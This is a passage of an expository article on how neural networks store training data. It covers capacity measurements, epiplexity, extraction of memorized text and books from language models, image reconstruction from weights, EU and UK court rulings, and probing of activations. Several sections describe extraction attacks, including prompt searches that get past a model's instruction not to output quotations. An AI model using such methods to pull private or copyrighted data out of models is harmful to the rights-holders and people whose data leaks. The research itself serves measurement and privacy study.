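| Allen-Zhu and Li, each fact seen 1,000 times | Facts about invented people | 2 |
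| Allen-Zhu and Li, each fact seen 100 times | Facts about invented people | 1 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | 0.78 to 0.83 |

One group found 2 bits and the other more than 3.5 partly because they counted different things. In the random strings, every token is data and every improvement on chance counts. Allen-Zhu and Li count the facts but not the wording, and they are interested in facts that a model can use flexibly, for example to answer a question about someone's birthday. Storing a fact in that form may take more room than storing a string that the model only has to continue.

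The amount of training also differed. The models trained on random strings processed about 2 billion of them, which is about 31,000 passes for a dataset of 65,536 strings. In the main biography experiments, each fact appeared at most 1,000 times. Tan and colleagues show that longer training can increase the amount stored. Their whole model had stored 3.04 bits per weight after 16,000 steps, 3.62 after 64,000 and 3.95 after 256,000. Allen-Zhu and Li, however, thought that training beyond 1,000 exposures might not raise their figure. None of these experiments changes one of these factors at a time, so it isn't clear how much each contributes. Allen-Zhu and Li tested quantization separately, although Morris and colleagues describe the 2-bit figure as an estimate from it. Rounding the trained weights to 8 bits left the capacity unchanged, and rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per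 weight.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) treats the two results as a range of 2 to 4 bits per weight that links a model's size to the number of facts it can hold. This is risky because only one of the two experiments measured facts. Capacity also depends on more than the number of weights. Adapters with about 37,000 weights stored 3.06 bits per weight on the layers that process one position at a time, but 2.03 on the attention layers, which combine information across positions. Tan and colleagues also attached an adapter to a frozen model with random weights. It stored only 0.71 bits per weight because the frozen output layer couldn't express confident predictions. When they added one trainable number to scale the outputs, the same adapter stored 3.23.

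At 3.6 bits per weight, the 8-billion-weight model from the first section could hold about 3.6 gigabytes, or 0.05% of its 7 terabytes of training text. This assumes the rate holds for models hundreds of times larger than those in the random-string experiments.

### What changed with real text

Morris and colleagues then trained models on short passages from web pages, after removing duplicates. As they enlarged the dataset, unintended memorization at first rose, as it had with random strings. Just before the dataset contained more bits than the model could hold, the model's predictions on new text were getting worse. Beyond that point, they improved, and unintended memorization began to fall. One explanation they suggest is that a model without room to store every passage separately has to store what the passages have in common.

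Despite the fall, the weights may have held as much information as before, but more of it about text in general. Part of the fall also comes from the comparison with the larger reference model. As the small model spread its capacity over more passages, the reference model more often predicted them better than the small model did. When that happens, the passage counts as zero, even if the small model retained something about it.

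Memorization was also very uneven. In a model with 20 million weights, trained on more text than it could memorize, the most memorized passages tended to contain rare words. Seventeen of the top twenty included text in languages other than English, such as Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew.

The type of training also affects memorization. Tan and colleagues trained the same adapter to add three-digit numbers, once with supervised training, which shows the model the correct answers, and once with GRPO, a kind of reinforcement learning that rewards the model for good answers among those it produces itself. At equal accuracy, the supervised adapter stored about three times as much information specific to its training examples as the GRPO adapter. When the researchers planted random two-digit secrets in the answers, supervised training stored 92% of their bits and GRPO stored none. Under GRPO, the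 model rarely or never guessed a secret, so it had nothing to be rewarded for.

### Information that comes from computation

All of these measures count information in a network only if it came from somewhere else. Finzi and colleagues argue that this gives the wrong answer for AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, without any human games. The rules of chess are fixed, so if the random choices in training come from a pseudorandom generator with a fixed seed, training has only one possible result and the weights have zero entropy. Their Kolmogorov complexity is also small, because a short program containing the rules, the training procedure and the seed could generate them. Yet the weights take up megabytes, and it seems wrong to say that the network has learned almost nothing.

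Both measures ignore the cost of running that short program, which in this case means repeating thousands of hours of training on specialized chips. Finzi and colleagues therefore set a time limit T. They consider programs P that can, within the limit, sample possible datasets and compute the probability of any given one. For a random dataset X, let P* be the program that minimizes

|P| + E[log₂(1/P(X))],

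where |P| is the program's length in bits. This is again the length of a message in two parts, first a model and then the data encoded with it. The length of P* is the *epiplexity* of X, the structure that a reader with limited time can extract. The second term, for P*, is the time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random to that reader.

For uniformly random strings, the best program gives every string the same probability. This program is very short, so the epiplexity is close to zero however long the strings are. The random-string experiments therefore filled the models' weights with memorized data that contained almost no structure.

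Epiplexity can be estimated by training a network on a stream of new data and recording its loss on each item before training on it. The sum of these losses is the length of a code for the data, and decoding the data this way also reproduces the trained network. Subtracting the number of bits needed to encode the same data with the finished network leaves an estimate for the network alone, which is the area under the loss curve above its final level. If the losses on five items are 10, 6, 4, 3 and 3 bits, and the finished network would need 3 bits for each, the estimate is 7 + 3 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 11 bits. On random data the loss never falls, and on very simple data it falls immediately, so both give low estimates.

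This estimate is a difference between two upper bounds, so it isn't a rigorous bound. The argument also doesn't show that the implied program meets the time limit. A stricter method encodes a second network, the student, which learns from data generated by the first. Each step takes about as many bits as the KL divergence between the two networks' predictions. Its estimates are typically several times smaller and take two to ten times as long to compute, but the two methods mostly rank datasets in the same order.

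A simpler experiment than chess shows how computation can create something to learn. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, in which a fixed rule updates every cell from its own value and those of its two neighbours. Eight bits can specify any such rule. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 updates from the starting row. The starting row determines the answer, so the answer has zero Shannon entropy given that row. But the results differed greatly between the three rules they tried. With rule 15, the models soon predicted the outcome perfectly and had little to learn. With rule 30, they made no progress, so the outcome was effectively random for them. With rule 54, they kept improving as they trained, and the estimated epiplexity was high.

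Epiplexity describes how much AlphaZero learned better than mutual information does. AlphaZero is less clearly a counterexample to defining encoding as mutual information, because it is reasonable to say that its weights contain no information about human games. Epiplexity is defined for a source of data and a time limit, so it can't be used to tell whether a network has kept a particular passage. It can also change abruptly with the time limit. In another experiment with rule 54, the estimate at first rose as the researchers allowed more computation. Past a certain point, a model that could compute the intermediate rows became the better choice, and the estimate dropped sharply, probably because that model had learned the short rule and could run it within the limit.

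## Encoding as data that can be recovered from the weights

Under one definition, a network encodes a passage if someone can recover the passage from it. This is more direct than counting bits, which estimates how much a network holds about its data but doesn't recover any of the data. With a language model, recovery can be as simple as typing the opening words and letting the model continue.

### Recovery by prompting

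A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) uses these probabilities to define a yes-or-no test. A string s is extractable with k tokens of context if some string p of k tokens comes directly before s in the training data, and the model outputs exactly s when it is given p and always takes the most probable next token (greedy decoding). For example, if the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number is" with "555-6789", the number is extractable with four words of context. In the paper's experiments, the model had to produce the next 50 tokens, or about 25 words.

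"Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models" tested how often the GPT-Neo models could complete passages from the Pile, their public 825-gigabyte training set. The sample deliberately overrepresented repeated text, so the percentages don't describe a typical passage, but they can still be compared. A model with ten times as many weights completed about 19 percentage points more of the passages, and passages that occurred more often in the Pile were easier to extract. The largest model, with 6 billion weights, completed 33% of the passages when given 50 tokens of context and 65% when given 450. Its weights were the same in both cases, so failure to complete a passage from one prompt doesn't show that the passage is absent from the weights.

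Greedy decoding can also miss a passage that the weights encode. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a Pythia model with 12 billion weights. The first 36 tokens the model generated matched the training text. The correct 37th token was only the second most probable, so greedy decoding chose another one and never returned to the passage. Drawing each token at random from the model's 40 most probable candidates, in proportion to their probabilities, produces the whole passage 16.2% of the time.

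They therefore call a passage (n, p)-discoverably extractable if n independent attempts produce it at least once with probability p or more. If one attempt succeeds with probability q, all n attempts fail with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, so the condition is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ ≥ p.

With q = 0.162, four attempts give a slightly better than even chance of producing the passage at least once, and 14 give more than 90%. A single pass over the passage gives the probability of each token, and q is the product of these probabilities, so nobody has to make the attempts. Hayes and colleagues don't recommend particular values of n and p. A credit card number that comes out once in many attempts may still be useful to a thief who can check which numbers are real.

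Both tests use the passage's own opening as the prompt. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, allow any prompt at all but take its length into account. Their adversarial compression ratio is

(tokens in the passage) / (tokens in the shortest prompt that makes the model output exactly the passage).

The ratio is the passage's length in tokens divided by the length of the shortest prompt that produces it. A training passage counts as memorized if this ratio is above a chosen threshold, here 1. In one case, adding two odd tokens to the request "Give me a famous quote." made a Llama 2 chat model output a 16-word quotation. If the quotation is 24 tokens long and the request is six, the full prompt is eight tokens long and the ratio is 24/8 = 3. If the shortest working prompt had been 30 tokens long, the ratio would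 have been 0.8, and the quotation would not have counted as memorized.

The search for short prompts starts with five random tokens and uses the model's gradients to decide which tokens to swap. After a success, it repeats with one token fewer, and after a failure, with five more. It can miss the shortest prompt, so the true ratio may be higher than the reported one.

This definition resembles K(x|w), since a short prompt and a program for running the network together make a short program that prints the passage from the weights. But it measures length in tokens instead of bits. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a freely chosen token can contain about 15 bits, while a good model can often encode ordinary prose in far fewer bits per token. At 5 bits per token, a 24-token sentence contains 120 bits, as many as eight freely chosen tokens, so in principle a ratio of 3 could arise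 even if the model had stored nothing about that sentence in particular. Schwarzschild and colleagues mention a stricter threshold that would deal with this, based on how far a reference model, another language model that had never seen the passage, could compress it.

Searching for prompts has the advantage of being harder to evade. A chat model instructed not to give famous quotes refused the plain request, but nearly the same number of added tokens as without the instruction still produced the quotation. In another experiment, a model learned facts about 200 invented authors and was then trained to forget some of them. After 16 steps of forgetting, it could not complete any of those answers exactly, but a considerable share of them still had a ratio above 1.

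### Books in open-weight models

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper, Lemley and colleagues used the probabilistic test to measure how much of a particular book a model has memorized. They took 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000, and tested 14 models whose weights anyone can download. They moved a 100-token window through each book ten characters at a time. At each position, they computed the probability that the model would continue the first 50 tokens with exactly the next 50.

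A 50-token continuation counted as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%, which requires an average probability of about 87% per token. The table shows how much of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *Sandman Slim* lies within continuations that reach higher thresholds. *Sandman Slim* is by Richard Kadrey, who sued Meta, the maker of the Llama models.

| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
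|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

All three models had trained on both books. At the 0.1% threshold, the coverage of *Harry Potter* in Llama 3.1 70B was about 96%, although the same model could complete only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3. An average over a whole dataset is therefore a poor estimate of how much of any one work a model has memorized. Most of the models had memorized little or nothing of most of the books, at least as measured with 50-token prompts. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, coverage in Llama 3.1 70B was about 12.5% with 50-token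 prompts and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts.

The coverage test supplies 50 tokens of the real text every time and might need 1,000 attempts to get the next 50, so high coverage doesn't mean that the model can reproduce the whole book on its own. Cooper and colleagues therefore also tried to regenerate *Harry Potter* from a single prompt, "Mr. and Mrs. D". Llama 3.1 70B continued the text 50 tokens at a time, using only its own output, while a search procedure kept the most probable of several continuations. The model tended to stop at the ends of chapters, so the program inserted the next chapter heading. This produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match. Cooper and colleagues describe this as an extreme case.

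### Text that the model could produce anyway

A model can output text that it hasn't stored. Most chat models will repeat a sentence if asked to, even one that nobody has written before. They can also count from 1 to 1,000 by following a rule, without a stored list. A definition of encoding based on recovery has to exclude both kinds of output.

Repetition is the easier kind to exclude. In the tests of Carlini and Hayes, the prompt is the text that came before the passage in the training data, so it can't normally contain the passage. In the test of Schwarzschild and colleagues, the prompt can be any text, but if it is shorter than the passage, it can't contain all of it. Their search can find a prompt for almost any output, including gibberish. But it found no prompt shorter than the output for any of 100 strings of random tokens, or for sentences from news articles published after the models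 were trained. It did find shorter prompts for almost half of the famous quotations tested on a Pythia model with 1.4 billion weights.

Text that a model can work out without memorizing it is harder to exclude. Carlini and colleagues gave their prompts to GPT-2 models, which had been trained on a different collection of web text. A GPT-2 model completed about 6% of the passages, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. The passages that GPT-2 completed were mostly number sequences, repetitions and common phrases. The definition would count these passages as extractable from GPT-Neo, so excluding them requires the comparison with GPT-2.

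The definition of Hayes and colleagues has the same weakness, but its probabilities let us measure how large the problem is. Cooper and colleagues ran their test on four books published after the Llama 3.1 models finished training. Only copyright notices and popular quotations reached the threshold. For one of the books, every other continuation had a probability below 10⁻¹⁵, a trillionth of the threshold. Chance and general skill at English are therefore very unlikely to explain the results for *Harry Potter*.

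The compression ratio handles this problem worst. Schwarzschild and colleagues acknowledge that "count from 1 to 1000" gets a very high ratio, and set such cases aside because they are mainly interested in creative works. The two toy tasks raise the same problem, since running either network returns all 32 labels. To tell which labels a network has stored, we have to know how predictable they were without it, so recovery needs a reference model, as the bit counts did.

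Researchers describe successful extraction in different ways. Hayes and colleagues write that models do not "contain" bitwise copies of their training data. They use "memorized" to mean only that the right prompt can make a model generate a very close copy of a training example. Cooper and colleagues hold that extracted text must have been encoded in the weights because it could not have come from anywhere else. (A. Feder Cooper is an author of both papers.) The two statements are compatible. The weights don't store the text letter by letter, as a text file would, but they are the only remaining source once we have ruled out the prompt, chance and general knowledge.

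### Reconstructing images from a classifier

A network that sorts images into two classes returns a single number, so nobody can prompt it to continue a training image. Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, recovered training images from such networks by working backwards from the weights. Their method relies on an equation that the trained weights θ approximately satisfy:

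θ = Σ λᵢ yᵢ ∇f(θ; xᵢ).

Here xᵢ is a training image, yᵢ is its label (1 or −1), f is the network's output, and ∇f(θ; xᵢ) is the behavioural gradient for that image. The coefficients λᵢ are zero or positive. In the equation, the weights are a weighted sum of the behavioural gradients at the training images.

It comes from a theorem about training that continues after the network has classified every example correctly. With the usual loss for two classes, larger outputs of the right sign always lower the loss, so the weights keep growing. But their direction converges to that of a stationary point of the problem of finding the smallest weights for which yᵢf(θ; xᵢ) is at least 1 for every training example. The equation, known as the stationarity condition, holds at such points. λᵢ can be positive only for examples where yᵢf(θ; xᵢ) is exactly 1. These examples lie on the margin and are the ones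 the network classifies least confidently.

In a network with one hidden layer, the condition has a simple meaning. If neuron j has incoming weights wⱼ and an outgoing weight vⱼ, it becomes

wⱼ = vⱼ Σ λᵢ yᵢ xᵢ,

where the sum includes only the images that switch neuron j on. The incoming weights of each neuron are thus a blend of training images. One blend wouldn't be enough to recover the originals, but a network with 1,000 hidden neurons provides 1,000 blends of different selections of images.

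Haim and colleagues used networks with two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons each. One of these had learned to tell animals from vehicles in 500 small photographs. Each photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, so there were about 1.5 million unknown values, and the network had about 4 million weights, each of which gives an equation. To solve for the photographs, the researchers did the following:

1. They started from 1,000 images of random noise, half with each label, and gave each a random coefficient.
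2. They computed the weighted sum of behavioural gradients for these images and measured its distance from the real weights.
3. They adjusted the images and coefficients step by step to reduce that distance, with penalties for negative coefficients and for pixel values outside the allowed range.

Some of the images remained noise, but others turned into slightly noisy versions of real training photographs. The procedure recovered dozens of photographs, although at most three or four neurons in the first layer had weights that looked like a training image on their own. The researchers ran it 100 times, which produced 100,000 candidates, and found the best ones by comparing them with the real training set. Someone without the training set would need another way to recognize a successful reconstruction.

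The method also depends on how the network was built and trained. The theorem requires that multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. Many common designs don't meet this requirement, although the method still reconstructed examples well from one network that didn't. The researchers trained for a million passes through the data, starting with very small weights in the first layer. They could expect to recover only examples on the margin, and larger training sets made recovery harder. *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction* (2023) extended the method to networks with more than two classes and to other losses. According to *ImpMIA* (2025), attacks of this kind still work only for simple networks with at most a few thousand training examples.

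Haim and colleagues couldn't fully explain why their search found the real photographs, because the equation wasn't guaranteed to have only one solution. *No Prior, No Leakage* (Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues, 2025) proves that it can have infinitely many. Suppose two training inputs, (2, 0) and (0, 2), have the same label, switch on the same neurons and have coefficients of 1. Together they contribute (2, 2) to each neuron's sum. A single input (1, 1) with a coefficient of 2 contributes the same amount, so one can't tell from the weights which training set was real. One can also split an input in two, such as (1, 1) into (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5), as long as the new inputs switch on the same neurons.

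If the training inputs leave some directions unused, as images of digits do when their borders are always black, the two halves of a split can be arbitrarily far apart. The equation still holds because the neurons don't respond to changes in those directions. Knowledge about the data, such as the range of possible pixel values, rules out the false solutions. When Refael and colleagues weakened this knowledge, the reconstructions moved further from the training data.

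They also conclude that networks trained for longer are less vulnerable, whereas Haim and colleagues had found that more training improved their reconstructions. The effect of longer training may depend on what the person reconstructing the data already knows. In either case, weights that don't determine a training set on their own can do so when combined with some knowledge about images.

### Finding text that would have the same effect

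This approach doesn't carry over directly to language models, because text can't change gradually the way a pixel can. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) choose existing text instead of generating it. Their method applies to fine-tuning, in which developers train a finished model further on a smaller dataset. Many developers publish the weights from before and after this step but keep the dataset private.

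The difference between the original and fine-tuned weights gives the direction in which fine-tuning moved the model. The method computes how training on each document in a large public collection would have moved the original model. It then selects documents one at a time so that their combined effect is as close as possible to the observed direction. For classification tasks, the labels come from the fine-tuned model.

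They tested how good a selection was by training a new copy of the original model on it. The table gives the accuracy after training on 1,000 Wikipedia passages picked at random, on 1,000 selected by this method, and on the real data.

| Task | Random passages | Selected passages | Real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles, 4 topics | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
| Encyclopedia entries, 14 categories | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
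| Film reviews, positive or negative | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |

The random passages also had labels from the fine-tuned model, so the improvement must come from the change in the weights. But the selected passages were hardly more similar to the real data than the random ones were. In the news task, the measure of shared vocabulary was 82.3% for the random passages and 85.0% for the selected ones. The method finds data that would have had a similar effect on the model, which is a weaker result than finding the real data. This may be enough for someone who wants to build a similar model, but an author could not use it to learn whether a particular book was in the training set.

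### Asking a language model to read the weights

Another possible decoder is a language model that reads the weights as text. In 2026, Takehi and colleagues reported that GPT-6 Astra could look at a small network's weights and name the game it had learned to play, or the language of the text it had trained on. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) tested how much such answers depend on the weights. Ahmed trained image classifiers with about 125,000 weights, printed every weight to three decimal places, and asked Claude Opus 5.5 what each network had trained on. Claude had no tools and could not run the network.

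Claude correctly named the training data of two networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 90% and 92% confidence. But it also answered CIFAR-10 for all three networks trained on photographs of fast food. When Ahmed scrambled the numbers within each part of a CIFAR-10 network, Claude still named CIFAR-10, though its confidence fell to 45%. Claude described photographs of animals when given a network that classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy.

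One experiment distinguished what Claude learned from a network's weights from what it remembered about CIFAR-10. In the usual order of the CIFAR-10 classes, the four kinds of vehicle are outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9. Ahmed moved them to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7 without changing what the network could do. Claude correctly found that these four outputs belonged together, which it could only have learned from the weights. But it named them according to the usual order, so it labelled the automobile and truck outputs as deer and horse. All nine of its interpretations of class pairs were wrong.

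A reader that always answered "CIFAR-10" would be like the decoder that ignores the weights and prints x. Claude did better than that, because with the same wording and the same numbers of inputs and outputs, it described a network trained on Japanese characters as having seen greyscale strokes, though it mistook them for digits. Most of the experiments were single runs, and following 125,000 numbers without a calculator may be too much for any reader, so the results are weak evidence of what a model could recover with tools.

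### Two courts

In November 2025, courts in London and Munich each ruled on whether a model's weights contained copyrighted works. In the Munich case, GEMA, which manages songwriters' rights in Germany, sued OpenAI over song lyrics. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) reports that the court ruled mainly for GEMA on 11 November. The court held that memorizing the lyrics in the model was itself an act of reproduction, separate from displaying them to users.

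The court's reasoning resembles the tests based on prompts. Both sides agreed that the lyrics had been in the training data. According to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*, very simple prompts, such as a request for the words of a named song, were enough to make the model output them, and the court ruled out coincidence because the texts were long and complex. The court rejected OpenAI's argument that GEMA should have to identify specific data inside the model. It found that the lyrics were "reproducibly fixed" in the model, in the translation by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), and that it did not need to decide how memorization works in detail. According to another law firm, CMS, it didn't matter that the lyrics existed only as probability values spread over many parameters.

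German law has an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. The court accepted that the exception covers copies made while preparing a training set, but not lyrics that remain in the trained model.

The London court had ruled a week earlier on a claim by Getty Images, which licenses photographs, against Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Training had taken place outside the United Kingdom, so Getty argued that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that training on the photographs had altered the weights. But she said that by the end of training "the Model itself does not store any of those Copyright Works" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2025). Slaughter and May's *High Court grants Getty permission to appeal copyright aspects* explains that the model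 was therefore not an infringing copy, because an infringing copy has to be a copy and the model had never contained one.

If encoding means that data can be recovered from the weights, the London and Munich rulings could both be correct for the models concerned. Burges Salmon's *Getty Images v Stability AI* points out that Getty never claimed that Stable Diffusion stored its photographs. Getty argued that the model was an infringing copy anyway, because making the weights in the United Kingdom would have infringed its rights. The London court therefore didn't have to decide whether photographs could be recovered, whereas in the Munich case anyone could get the lyrics by asking the model for them. The London ruling does reject a looser definition, under which weights encode whatever influenced them.

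In July 2026, the Munich court ruled for GEMA against Suno, a company whose model generates music. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court again treated memorization in the model as copying. The court compared the model to a JPEG image or an MP3 file, which also let people recover a work without storing it exactly. According to the article, this directly contradicts the London ruling.

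Mrs Justice Smith gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025, and the case reached the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. A central question in the appeal is whether a model must store a copy of a work to count as an infringing copy of it.

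## Encoding in activations as what a decoder can read

The song lyrics in the Munich case were in the model's weights. During a run, a model also holds the user's prompt in its activations, and researchers often want to know what else the activations contain, such as the grammar of a sentence or a prediction of who wrote it. An obvious measure of how much a layer encodes, the mutual information between the input and the layer's activations, has an immediate problem.

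Take the 32 equally likely strings of the toy tasks as the input X, and let T be the activations of one layer. The network makes no random choices, so X determines T and H(T|X) is zero. The mutual information is therefore

I(X;T) = H(T) − H(T|X) = H(T).

If every string produces different activations, H(T) is 5 bits, which is the whole input. This holds for a network that has learned the lookup table and for one with random weights. It even holds for a first-bit network in which the effect of the other four bits has shrunk to a millionth of its former size, as long as the effect isn't exactly zero. H(T) is smaller only if some strings produce exactly equal activations or if rounding makes them equal.

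### The information bottleneck dispute

A dispute about how networks learn centred on rounding. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes the information bottleneck principle, according to which the best representation for a task contains all the information in the input that matters for the task and nothing else. (Ben Baker, a philosopher, is not the Garrett Baker of the 2022 exercise.) An ideal layer for either toy task would therefore keep only the answer.

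*Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, 2017) reported that training moves networks towards this ideal. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained small networks of tanh neurons to classify 12-bit strings. To measure mutual information, they divided each neuron's range, from −1 to 1, into 30 equal bins and recorded only which bin each activation fell into. The layers' information about the input rose early in training and then slowly fell. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby called this fall compression and thought it explained why networks do well on new data.

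A single neuron can show the same rise and fall without losing any information. Suppose the neuron computes tanh(wx), where the input x is equally likely to be any whole number from −4 to 4 except 0, and so carries 3 bits. The activations are sorted into bins 0.2 wide, and the weight w grows, as weights tend to do in training. Each negative input gives the same activation as its positive counterpart, with a minus sign.

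| Weight w | Activations for x = 1, 2, 3, 4 | Information after binning | Actual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.100, 0.197, 0.291, 0.380 | 2 bits | 3 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.462, 0.762, 0.905, 0.964 | 2.5 bits | 3 bits |
| 2 | 0.964, 0.999, 1.000, 1.000 | 1 bit | 3 bits |

When the weight is large, tanh outputs are close to their limits, so the activations concentrate in the two end bins, but the exact activation still identifies the input.

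Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, traced the compression phase to this effect. Tanh networks compressed, but ReLU networks generally didn't. A ReLU neuron has no upper limit, so larger weights spread its positive values further apart. Whether a network compressed had no evident relation to how well it generalized. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, pointed out that the true mutual information in networks like the original tanh ones is either constant or infinite, so it can't fall during training. They added a little noise to every neuron, which makes the mutual information finite and lets it vary. Some of their networks did then compress, because the activations for inputs of the same class formed tight clusters. The binned estimates had been measuring this clustering.

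Clustering is a real change in a network, but the number of bits it removes depends on how much noise the researcher chooses to add. Garrett Baker's team made a similar choice when they treated activations within 0.00001 of each other as equal.

### Language models keep the whole prompt

*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that transformers, the networks behind most language models, are not strictly invertible, because several of their components can send different vectors to the same result. One standard step, for example, rescales each vector to a fixed size, so a vector and its double come out almost the same. But a prompt is a sequence of tokens from a finite vocabulary, so only a scattered set of vectors ever reaches those components, and no two of these vectors have to produce the same result.

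Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that they almost never do. Let r(s; θ) be the model's final activation vector at the last token of a prompt s, when its weights are θ. Suppose the starting weights come from a continuous distribution, such as a normal one, and training takes any finite number of gradient steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. Then, with probability one, any two different prompts within the model's length limit have different vectors. The proof goes roughly as follows:

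1. Fix two prompts and let h(θ) be the squared distance between their vectors. If the model's components are all analytic (smooth enough to equal their own power series), so is h.
2. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. There are weights that give the two prompts different vectors, for instance by making the last position copy the first token at which they differ. So h isn't zero everywhere.
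3. Randomly chosen starting weights therefore have probability zero of making the two prompts collide. The number of prompts is finite, so the same is true for all pairs together.
4. A gradient step can stretch and bend regions of weight space, but, apart from a set of weights with no volume, it can't flatten a region that has volume into one that has none. Training therefore can't bring about a collision either, except with probability zero.

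One can still build a collision by hand, for example by giving two tokens identical embeddings. The proof also doesn't cover rounded weights, or ReLU neurons, which have a corner at 0.

They then looked for collisions in six language models. Among 100,000 prompts drawn from encyclopedia articles, web text and computer code, which make about 5 billion pairs, they found no two vectors within 10⁻⁶ of each other. For Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest distance was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.620 after the last. In another test, they took the ten prompts with the closest vectors and added every possible next token to each. This gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, and they again found no collisions.

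Nikolaou and colleagues could also recover prompts. Their method needs the activations at every position in one layer. It tries tokens until one reproduces the activation at the first position, then keeps that token and moves on to the next position. For 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small's activations, averaging 28 seconds per prompt, compared with over an hour when trying tokens in random order. The theorem implies that the last vector alone is enough in principle, but they leave an efficient method for this to future work.

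The theorem assumes exact real numbers and can fail at finite precision. The final vector in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 entries. If each entry has 16 bits, there are at most 2^65,536 possible vectors. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, there are about 2^67,900 prompts of 4,000 tokens, so some prompts must share a vector. Nearly all of these prompts are gibberish, and nobody is likely to find such a pair by accident.

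For ordinary prompts, then, a definition based on mutual information implies that the activations encode every property of the text, including its topic, its language and whether its number of letters is prime. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that a failure to read a property of the prompt from the activations isn't due to missing information. To say anything more specific about a layer, we have to limit the decoder.

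### Linear probes

The usual limit is to allow only decoders that take a weighted sum of the activations. Such a decoder is called a linear probe. To test whether a layer encodes, say, whether a film review is positive, a researcher does the following:

1. Collect reviews and label each one 1 for positive or 0 for negative.
2. Run the network on each review, without changing its weights, and record the layer's activation vector h.
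3. Fit a vector w and a number c so that 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + c)) is as close as possible to the label, using only some of the reviews. This value is the probe's probability that the review is positive.
4. Measure how well the probe predicts the labels of the remaining reviews.

A linear probe can fail to read a property that the activations completely determine. Suppose a layer's two activations are bits a and b, and the property is their XOR. The probe has to make w₁a + w₂b + c positive for (1, 0) and (0, 1) and negative for (0, 0) and (1, 1). Adding the two positive conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2c > 0, and adding the two negative ones gives w₁ + w₂ + 2c < 0, so no choice of weights and bias works. A small network with a hidden layer could compute the XOR from the same activations.

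A linear probe can also succeed for the wrong reason. If a layer of an untrained network has 31 neurons, the probe has 31 weights and a constant, which gives it as many adjustable numbers as there are strings in the lookup task (32). Unless the activation vectors line up in a special way, one can choose those numbers to return any of the 4.3 billion lookup tables without error. The table is then in the probe rather than in the network, just as the data was in the pad that could turn any weights into any file.

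### Checking what the probe has learned

Testing on new inputs doesn't always detect such a probe. Suppose the task is to name the part of speech of each word in a sentence. The test sentences may be new, but most of their words will have appeared in training, so a probe could do well by identifying each word and outputting the part of speech it usually had in training.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn in this way. In a control task, every word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. The network can't have encoded these labels, so the probe has to learn them. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe that scores 97% on the real task and 92% on the control task has a selectivity of only 5 points.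 In their experiments on ELMo, an early language model, linear probes and probes with a hidden layer were about equally good at identifying parts of speech, but those with a hidden layer did much better on the control task, so their accuracy on the real task was weaker evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, count what the probe learns as part of the description length instead of subtracting it afterwards. One of their methods works like the estimate of epiplexity, encoding each block of labels using a probe trained on the blocks before it. The total number of bits is low only if the probe can predict labels well after seeing few of them. They found that this total could distinguish a real task from a control task even when the probe's accuracy was about the same on both.

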